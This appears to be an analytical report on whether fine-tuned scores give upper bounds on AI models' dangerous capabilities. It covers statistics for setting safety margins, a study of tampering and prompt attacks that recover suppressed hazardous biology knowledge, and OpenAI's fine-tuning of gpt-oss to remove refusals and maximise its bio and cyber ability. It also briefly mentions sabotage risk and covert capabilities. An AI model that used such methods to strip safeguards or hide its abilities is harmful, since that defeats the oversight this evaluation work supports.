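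A small error in the substitute can also become a large one in the real task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps that must all succeed, and the evaluator tests single steps. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the attack 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If a better format raises the success rate per step to 97%, the model completes it 54% of the time. A margin of 7 points would cover the error on the single-step test, but the error on the full attack is 42 points. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which raises both completion rates.

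### How much could a thousand formats add?

Chapman's worry about many small actors depends on how much fine-tuned scores vary between formats. Suppose that they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected best of n independent scores is

60 + 4E(n), where E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The integral is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022). The integral is 1.54 for 10 formats, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the expected best scores are about 66%, 70% and 73%.

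The best score grows slowly with the number of formats and becomes more predictable. According to an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, its standard deviation is about 2.3 points with 10 formats and 1.4 with 1,000.

An evaluator who tried a single typical format would report a score about 13 points below the best of 1,000 formats. The first few extra formats would help most, since keeping the best of 10 would reduce the expected gap to about 7 points, and keeping the best of 100 would reduce it to about 3.

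These results depend on three assumptions: scores follow a bell curve, formats are independent, and scores have no upper limit. The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points, except that the 68% limit lowers both very slightly.

| Invented distribution of fine-tuned scores | Expected best of 10 (%) | Expected best of 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
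| Bell curve, independent formats | 66.2 | 73.0 |
| Bell curve, correlation of 0.5 between formats | 64.4 | 69.2 |
| Bell curve, but the model cannot exceed 68% | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Every score from 53.1% to 66.9% equally likely | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| 99% of formats give 59.6% and 1% give 99.8% | 63.4 | 99.8 |

In the last row, which is the dangerous case, an evaluator who tried ten formats would have a 90% chance of missing every exceptional one, in which case all ten scores would be 59.6%. Among 1,000 outsiders, at least one would almost certainly find a format that gives 99.8%. Real scores are unlikely to be this extreme, but the mean and standard deviation alone don't rule it out.

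Correlation among the formats people try usually helps the evaluator. If 1,000 people all choose from the same 20 layouts, they try at most 20 different formats, and the expected best score is about 67.5%. Chapman's chess prompts suggest the effective number can be even smaller, since different wordings of the one-block layout scored about the same after training. But once one person publishes a format that works, everyone else can copy it.

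If the intuition that Chapman attacks is right, there is a limit that the model's score would not exceed even if we tried a million formats. If several formats reach the same score after long training, that is some evidence of such a limit. The evidence is weak if the formats are all similar, because the limit may apply only to formats of that kind.

### Setting a safety margin

The expected best score is too low to serve as a bound, because the actual best of 1,000 formats would exceed it about 45% of the time. A better choice is a threshold T that all n formats will stay below with a probability of, say, 95%. With independent scores on a bell curve, T satisfies

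Φ((T − 60)/4)ⁿ = 0.95.

T is about 70.3% for 10 formats and about 75.5% for 1,000. With 1,000 formats, a typical score of 60% would need a margin of more than 15 points.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from a few training runs. If scores on ten formats have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly be as high as 6.6 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% range). That would raise the threshold for 1,000 formats to about 86%. With 30 formats, the plausible maximum drops to 5.1 points and the threshold to about 80%. Most of the extra margin comes from not knowing how much formats differ, and more training runs can reduce it.

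Some of the measured variation between formats comes from the choice of test questions. This alone gives a score of 60% on 300 questions a standard error of 2.8 points. If each format is tested on its own random set of 300 questions and the measured standard deviation is 4 points, the choice of questions accounts for half of the variance. Subtracting it leaves a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the expected best of 1,000 falls from 73% to 69%. Variation from luck in the training run shouldn't be subtracted, because an outsider who gets a lucky run really does have a better model.

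The evaluator could avoid all these assumptions by trying enough formats, but this takes many training runs. If the evaluator tries m formats, outsiders try n, and all of them come from the same pool, then the evaluator has the best one with probability m/(m + n), however the scores are distributed. To be 95% sure of matching the best of 1,000 outside attempts, the evaluator would need 19,000 runs. An evaluator who tries fewer has to assume something about how rare very good formats are.

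The margin also has to cover failures of the other premises. An evaluator might allow 6 points for a learning curve that is still rising and more for differences between the test and the real task. Adding these allowances together is usually cautious, but the total can be too small when the problems make each other worse, as when a bad format also increases the amount of data the model needs.

### Do outsiders have a better method?

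Redwood Research proposes comparing the labour and skill available to developers and attackers. If a developer hires 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse a model, they probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. Both groups can read about better fine-tuning methods when researchers publish them. So if the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too.

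The comparison works only for a particular group at a particular time. As Redwood Research points out, no developer can hire a team that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community. Developers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. If the score rises too far, they can restrict access to a model kept on their own servers, but they can't take back parameters they have already released.

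New methods can add far more than the margins calculated above. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) sorted the methods then known into five types: using tools, better prompting, programs built around the model, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 result by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason before answering. An improvement of that size would raise a score of 4% to 80%.

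The same document concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop trying. It aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. Anyone who reports a bound on that basis has to specify the actor and the date, and the bound stops applying when the methods change.

### Fine-tuning against unseen prompts

Researchers can't test a bound against methods that don't exist yet, but they can hold out some existing methods and see whether those beat the fine-tuned score. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Their experiment comes closest to a direct test of the prompt-only version.

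They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and applied eight methods for making it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had released, which made 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge in two ways:

- Five prompt attacks added text to the questions. Some searched for strings of tokens that raised the score, one had another language model write the text, and one used a hand-written introduction that presented the questions as an expert-checked answer key.
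- Six tampering attacks changed the model's parameters or internal states. Four of them were forms of fine-tuning or removed some of the parameters, and two disturbed the model's internal processing.

Every model was tested on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The main fine-tuning attacks trained on biology papers, which in some runs were harmless, so the training format differed from the test format.

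For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then compared it with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the co-authors linked to the institute knew about, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning also took little compute, with at most 50 training steps on 64 to 400 texts. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the best model's score by more than 25 points. Two of the prompt attacks needed thousands of passes through the model. These results support the cost clause in Chapman's reconstruction for a user with access to the parameters, because searching for a prompt on these models took more compute than fine-tuning and achieved less.

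The table gives scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods. Guessing would give about 25%.

| WMDP-Bio score (%) | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no forgetting | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR, designed to resist fine-tuning | 28 | 29 | 36 |

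In the first row, a prompt reached 75% on the ordinary model, which nobody had trained to forget anything, while the best tampering attack reached only 71%, so the attack's score was not an upper bound. Evaluators mostly want bounds for models like this one. Adding a margin of 5 points would have covered the difference, but we can't tell from one model whether 5 points is usually enough.

Che and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, which tested whether nine versions of the same Llama model would comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning matched or beat the five prompt attacks on eight of them. The exception was a model whose makers had trained it to comply with everything. Fine-tuning seems to have a large advantage when training has suppressed a behaviour, and little or none when the behaviour is already available.

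The models trained to forget give another reason to doubt that a fine-tuned score is an upper bound. The original model scored 70%, but the best tampering attack restored the best version from only one of the eight forgetting methods to that level. RMU's recovered score was still 13 points short. Either forgetting had destroyed some of the knowledge, or the attacks failed to recover it. If the attacks failed, even a fine-tuned score that beats every prompt would be too low to be an upper bound.

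Che and colleagues report other limits. Their fine-tuning attacks on refusals did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack that spreads a request over several messages. Success in recovering WMDP-Bio answers also poorly predicted performance on the UK institute's own biology evaluation, which is relevant to the premise that the test resembles the real task. Nearly all of the 65 models are successive versions from eight training runs on one base model, so the sample is less varied than it may appear.

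So the study supports the prompt-only version as a rule of thumb, but only for models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, knowledge or behaviour that training has suppressed, single-message prompts, and the same test throughout. It doesn't test the re-tuning version, because it didn't compare several training formats. Che and colleagues recommend using tampering attacks in addition to prompt attacks. When they tried to predict the most successful prompt attack on a model from the results of four other attacks, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

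### The best reply to Chapman

Someone could accept most of this and still hold the weaker claim, made in the comments on the chess study, that serious fine-tuning gets more out of a model than serious prompting. Chapman's results don't contradict that claim. They show that his fine-tuned models differed by format, not that a careful search over prompts would have beaten a careful search over training runs that also varied the format.

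The evidence for this weaker claim is fairly good. Fine-tuning did better in nearly all of Che and colleagues' comparisons, and it succeeded where prompting failed in the original experiments on password-locked models. The exceptions include the Gemini tests with new facts and two locked Mistral models, for which solved examples worked better than fine-tuning. In both cases the fine-tuning may have been far from the best possible, so these results are stronger evidence against ordinary fine-tuning than against very thorough fine-tuning.

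The best fine-tuned score can be well below what prompting the original model achieves. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both cases, with prompts for the original model averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and fine-tuning runs averaging 60% with a standard deviation of 4. The best of ten training runs will average 66% and the best of ten prompts 62%, so fine-tuning does better with equal numbers of attempts. But trying a prompt takes much less compute than a training run, so many more prompts can be tried. The best of 1,000 prompts will average about 76%, 10 points higher than the best of ten training runs.

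Che and colleagues' prompt attacks used far more than ten prompts but still scored lower than fine-tuning on the suppressed models, so their prompts must have been worse or less varied than those in this example. Prompt attacks scored higher than fine-tuning on the original model, where the two methods started on more equal terms. An evaluator who accepts the weaker claim therefore has a good reason to fine-tune, but should still search for good prompts and report the higher of the two scores.

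## How developers and institutes use fine-tuning to test for dangerous abilities

Many AI developers have published frameworks that set thresholds of dangerous ability and describe the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches one. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve such developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. To show that a model falls short of a threshold, a developer needs an upper bound on its ability, so the fine-tuning and the choice of prompt format both matter.

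### What the frameworks ask for

OpenAI has changed its position on fine-tuning. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI noted that fine-tuning or specially written prompts might bring out more of a model's ability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the April 2025 revision but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

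OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework describes any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its abilities, according to text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The article also reports that OpenAI plans to run cheap evaluations often and more rigorous ones less often. If every score is a lower bound, OpenAI needs a margin or further argument to place a model below a threshold. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework again by August 2026.

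Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to seek "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations. Scaffolding is software built around a model, and inference compute is the computing power the model uses while answering. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning and trying several prompt formats, but the framework doesn't require either.

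Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. This margin is mainly there in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If an evaluator also relies on it to cover a bad prompt format, the margin may be too small for both. Suppose that a score of 80% marks the critical level and 70% sets off an alert. A model that scores 68% on the evaluator's format, but would score 76% on a better one, doesn't set off the alert. If the model then improves by 6 points before the next assessment, it would score 82% on the better format, which is above the critical level.

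Google DeepMind recognizes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for abilities in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. For these abilities, it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up the company's own work. This avoids an artificial test format, but it measures only what employees have gotten out of the model so far.

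Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. A large distance can make up for weak elicitation. If a model scores 10% and the threshold corresponds to 80%, a prompt format that lowers its score by 15 points doesn't change the conclusion.

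It is harder to measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it considered the risk of substantially underestimating its models low. The earlier policy had also called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish it. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so it had used observations and rough predictions instead.

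The main guidance in the European Union is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

A developer's safety framework on the website of METR (2025) calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". It lets the evaluator decide how many formats to test and how large the margin should be. One could argue that testing a single format is no longer state of the art, because researchers have published evidence that the format can change the result. But an evaluator could also claim to meet the standard with one excellent training run.

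Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write the studies by Taylor and colleagues and by Che and colleagues. Both studies recommend training or otherwise modifying a model instead of relying on prompts alone. These are research recommendations, however, and neither study compared several training formats for the same task.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Fine-tuning matters most when a developer releases a model's parameters. OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

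To test for dangerous abilities before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a nearly finished version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

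They mainly used reinforcement learning, with the same methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general scientific ability. Without this step, one biology test with long answers could not have measured the model's ability, because the released model refused every question and scored zero. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

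For biology, the researchers combined public and internal question sets with training in web browsing, which had raised scores in earlier work. They also looked for the ability furthest below expert level, which was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and built extra training examples for it. One of the final tests was new and used 52 protocols that experts had worked with but that were not online, so a model was less likely to find or remember the answers.

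For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. They trained the model on 264 challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, so that choice could not inflate the final score.

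The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas.

| Area | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| Biology, four external tests | About equal on average |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse; training raised the score slightly, within the margin of error |
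| Simulated computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had not refused those tasks in the first place and rarely found useful information online. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases.

### Other methods, but no comparison of formats

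Wallace and colleagues then tried to improve on their cybersecurity result. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3, and also on gpt-oss's rewordings of them. In another experiment, the model generated several options for each next step and chose among them. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

The reworded solutions are the closest the study comes to a test of prompt formats, but rewording them changes y, not x, in the notation introduced at the start. The study reports no comparison between prompt formats, so it doesn't test whether the re-tuning version of the bound holds across them.

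The biology training material came from many sources, and the tests included multiple-choice, short-answer and long-answer questions. The model could also reason before answering. These features make it less likely that one bad format lowered every score, but we can't tell from the published results how much a different format would have raised them.

The format of the tools may have mattered more in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures there to general weaknesses on long tasks, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They also mention trouble using tools, including parsing errors, but do not say how often these occurred. If parsing errors were common, a simpler command format might have raised the score without making the model better at hacking.

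An attacker can also try the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of professional challenges that gpt-oss would solve at least once in k attempts as

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate for one attempt and α describes how strongly the attempts are correlated. If α = 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that the model tends to repeat its failures. For example, if p is 20%, it takes 7 attempts to solve at least 75% of challenges when α = 1 and 39 when α = 0.5. From their own data, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts.

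This estimate is for repeated attempts under one setup. Switching formats between attempts might make the failures less alike, which would raise α and reduce the number of attempts needed. This is plausible because Sadrieh found that different templates often succeed on different questions, though the challenges are much longer tasks than the ones Sadrieh studied.

### How much the comparison with o3 supports

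OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even with fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a threshold that no test score corresponds to exactly.

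The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that gpt-oss is below High, because gpt-oss does no better than o3 overall and o3 is below High. The margin is the gap between gpt-oss and o3 plus the gap between o3 and the High threshold. On the external biology tests, the first gap was roughly zero, so a prompt format that added a few points to gpt-oss's score would have put it ahead of o3. Whether that would have mattered depends on how far below High o3 was. This was a real question because OpenAI was already treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

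The cybersecurity conclusion was better supported, because the fine-tuned model failed on every simulated network when it was given no hints. A new prompt format could still have improved its results, but changing the conclusion would have required a gain of much more than a few points.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already do with other open models. On most biology tests, another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. This argument depends less on an upper bound, because it compares gpt-oss with other models. The researchers did not fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably understates what they can do and overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds. But the researchers warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

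Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their study attempts the five-step inference Chapman describes, with stronger data and training than his, but it doesn't test his fourth step.

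### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

Developers can respond to a weak upper bound by adding safeguards before they are sure they need them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic did not cite a fine-tuned score to explain the decision. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that the case for safety would not depend on the threshold decision alone.

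Anthropic has since put more emphasis on such reports. In its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, it argues in part that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that they are stronger than it believes. By November, Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

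OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews of both models and safeguards at each stage of development and deployment.

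A developer that assumes a model is dangerous needs evidence that its safeguards work, rather than proof of an upper bound on the model's ability. This approach is available while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but mostly not once the parameters are public, because users can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Upper bounds are therefore most important for open models like gpt-oss, and they are also hardest to establish for those models.

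### Checks that an evaluator could afford

The experiments on prompt formats suggest five additions to an ordinary fine-tuning evaluation:

1. **Fine-tune on several formats.** They should differ in structure, for example by putting the information in one message or several. Chapman's chess models reached similar scores with different wordings of the same layout, so five rewordings may reveal little.
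2. **Test on formats kept out of training.** This is a direct check on the re-prompting version of the bound. The evaluator should choose the best format on one set of questions and measure its score on another.
3. **Publish the whole S(i, j) table.** It should include the original model with the best prompts available, since prompting sometimes beats fine-tuning.
4. **Count unreadable outputs and refusals separately.** Otherwise a failure of format compliance can look like a lack of ability.
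5. **Repeat the evaluation as methods improve.** An old bound doesn't cover new methods.

Comparing four training formats across eight test formats requires four training runs and 40 sets of test scores, including eight for the original model. This would be cheap for an evaluation with short training runs, like Che and colleagues', but expensive for one like OpenAI's if each run used a large part of a budget in the millions.

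When full runs are expensive, an evaluator could compare formats in short runs and give only the best two a full run. This could eliminate a format that starts badly but ends well, like the one in the invented learning curves that needed four times as much data. The short runs should therefore use at least two amounts of data, and the evaluator should keep any format whose score is still rising quickly.

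Developers already do parts of this.

| Check | Closest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|
| Several training formats | Google DeepMind's "other augmentations" could include them; OpenAI compared training methods for gpt-oss |
| Formats kept out of training | OpenAI kept whole tests out of training, but did not report a comparison of formats |
| The full S(i, j) table | OpenAI published scores from before and after fine-tuning |
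| Separate counts of unreadable outputs and refusals | OpenAI identified refusals on some tests and mentioned parsing errors without counting them |
| Repeated evaluation | Google DeepMind and Anthropic set intervals in 2024; OpenAI treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound |

The rules on when to repeat tests come closest to what the evidence supports. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources used to train a model. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another for a later version if its abilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. The 2024 rule was in one respect better suited to this problem, because an outsider can discover a better format for a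 model that hasn't changed.

In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. There is a trade-off between frequency and thoroughness, since frequent tests with one hurried prompt may find less than a thorough search twice a year. An evaluator could do the thorough search every six months and, in between, test the saved fine-tuned models on any new format that researchers report. These interim tests require no training and would catch some failures early.
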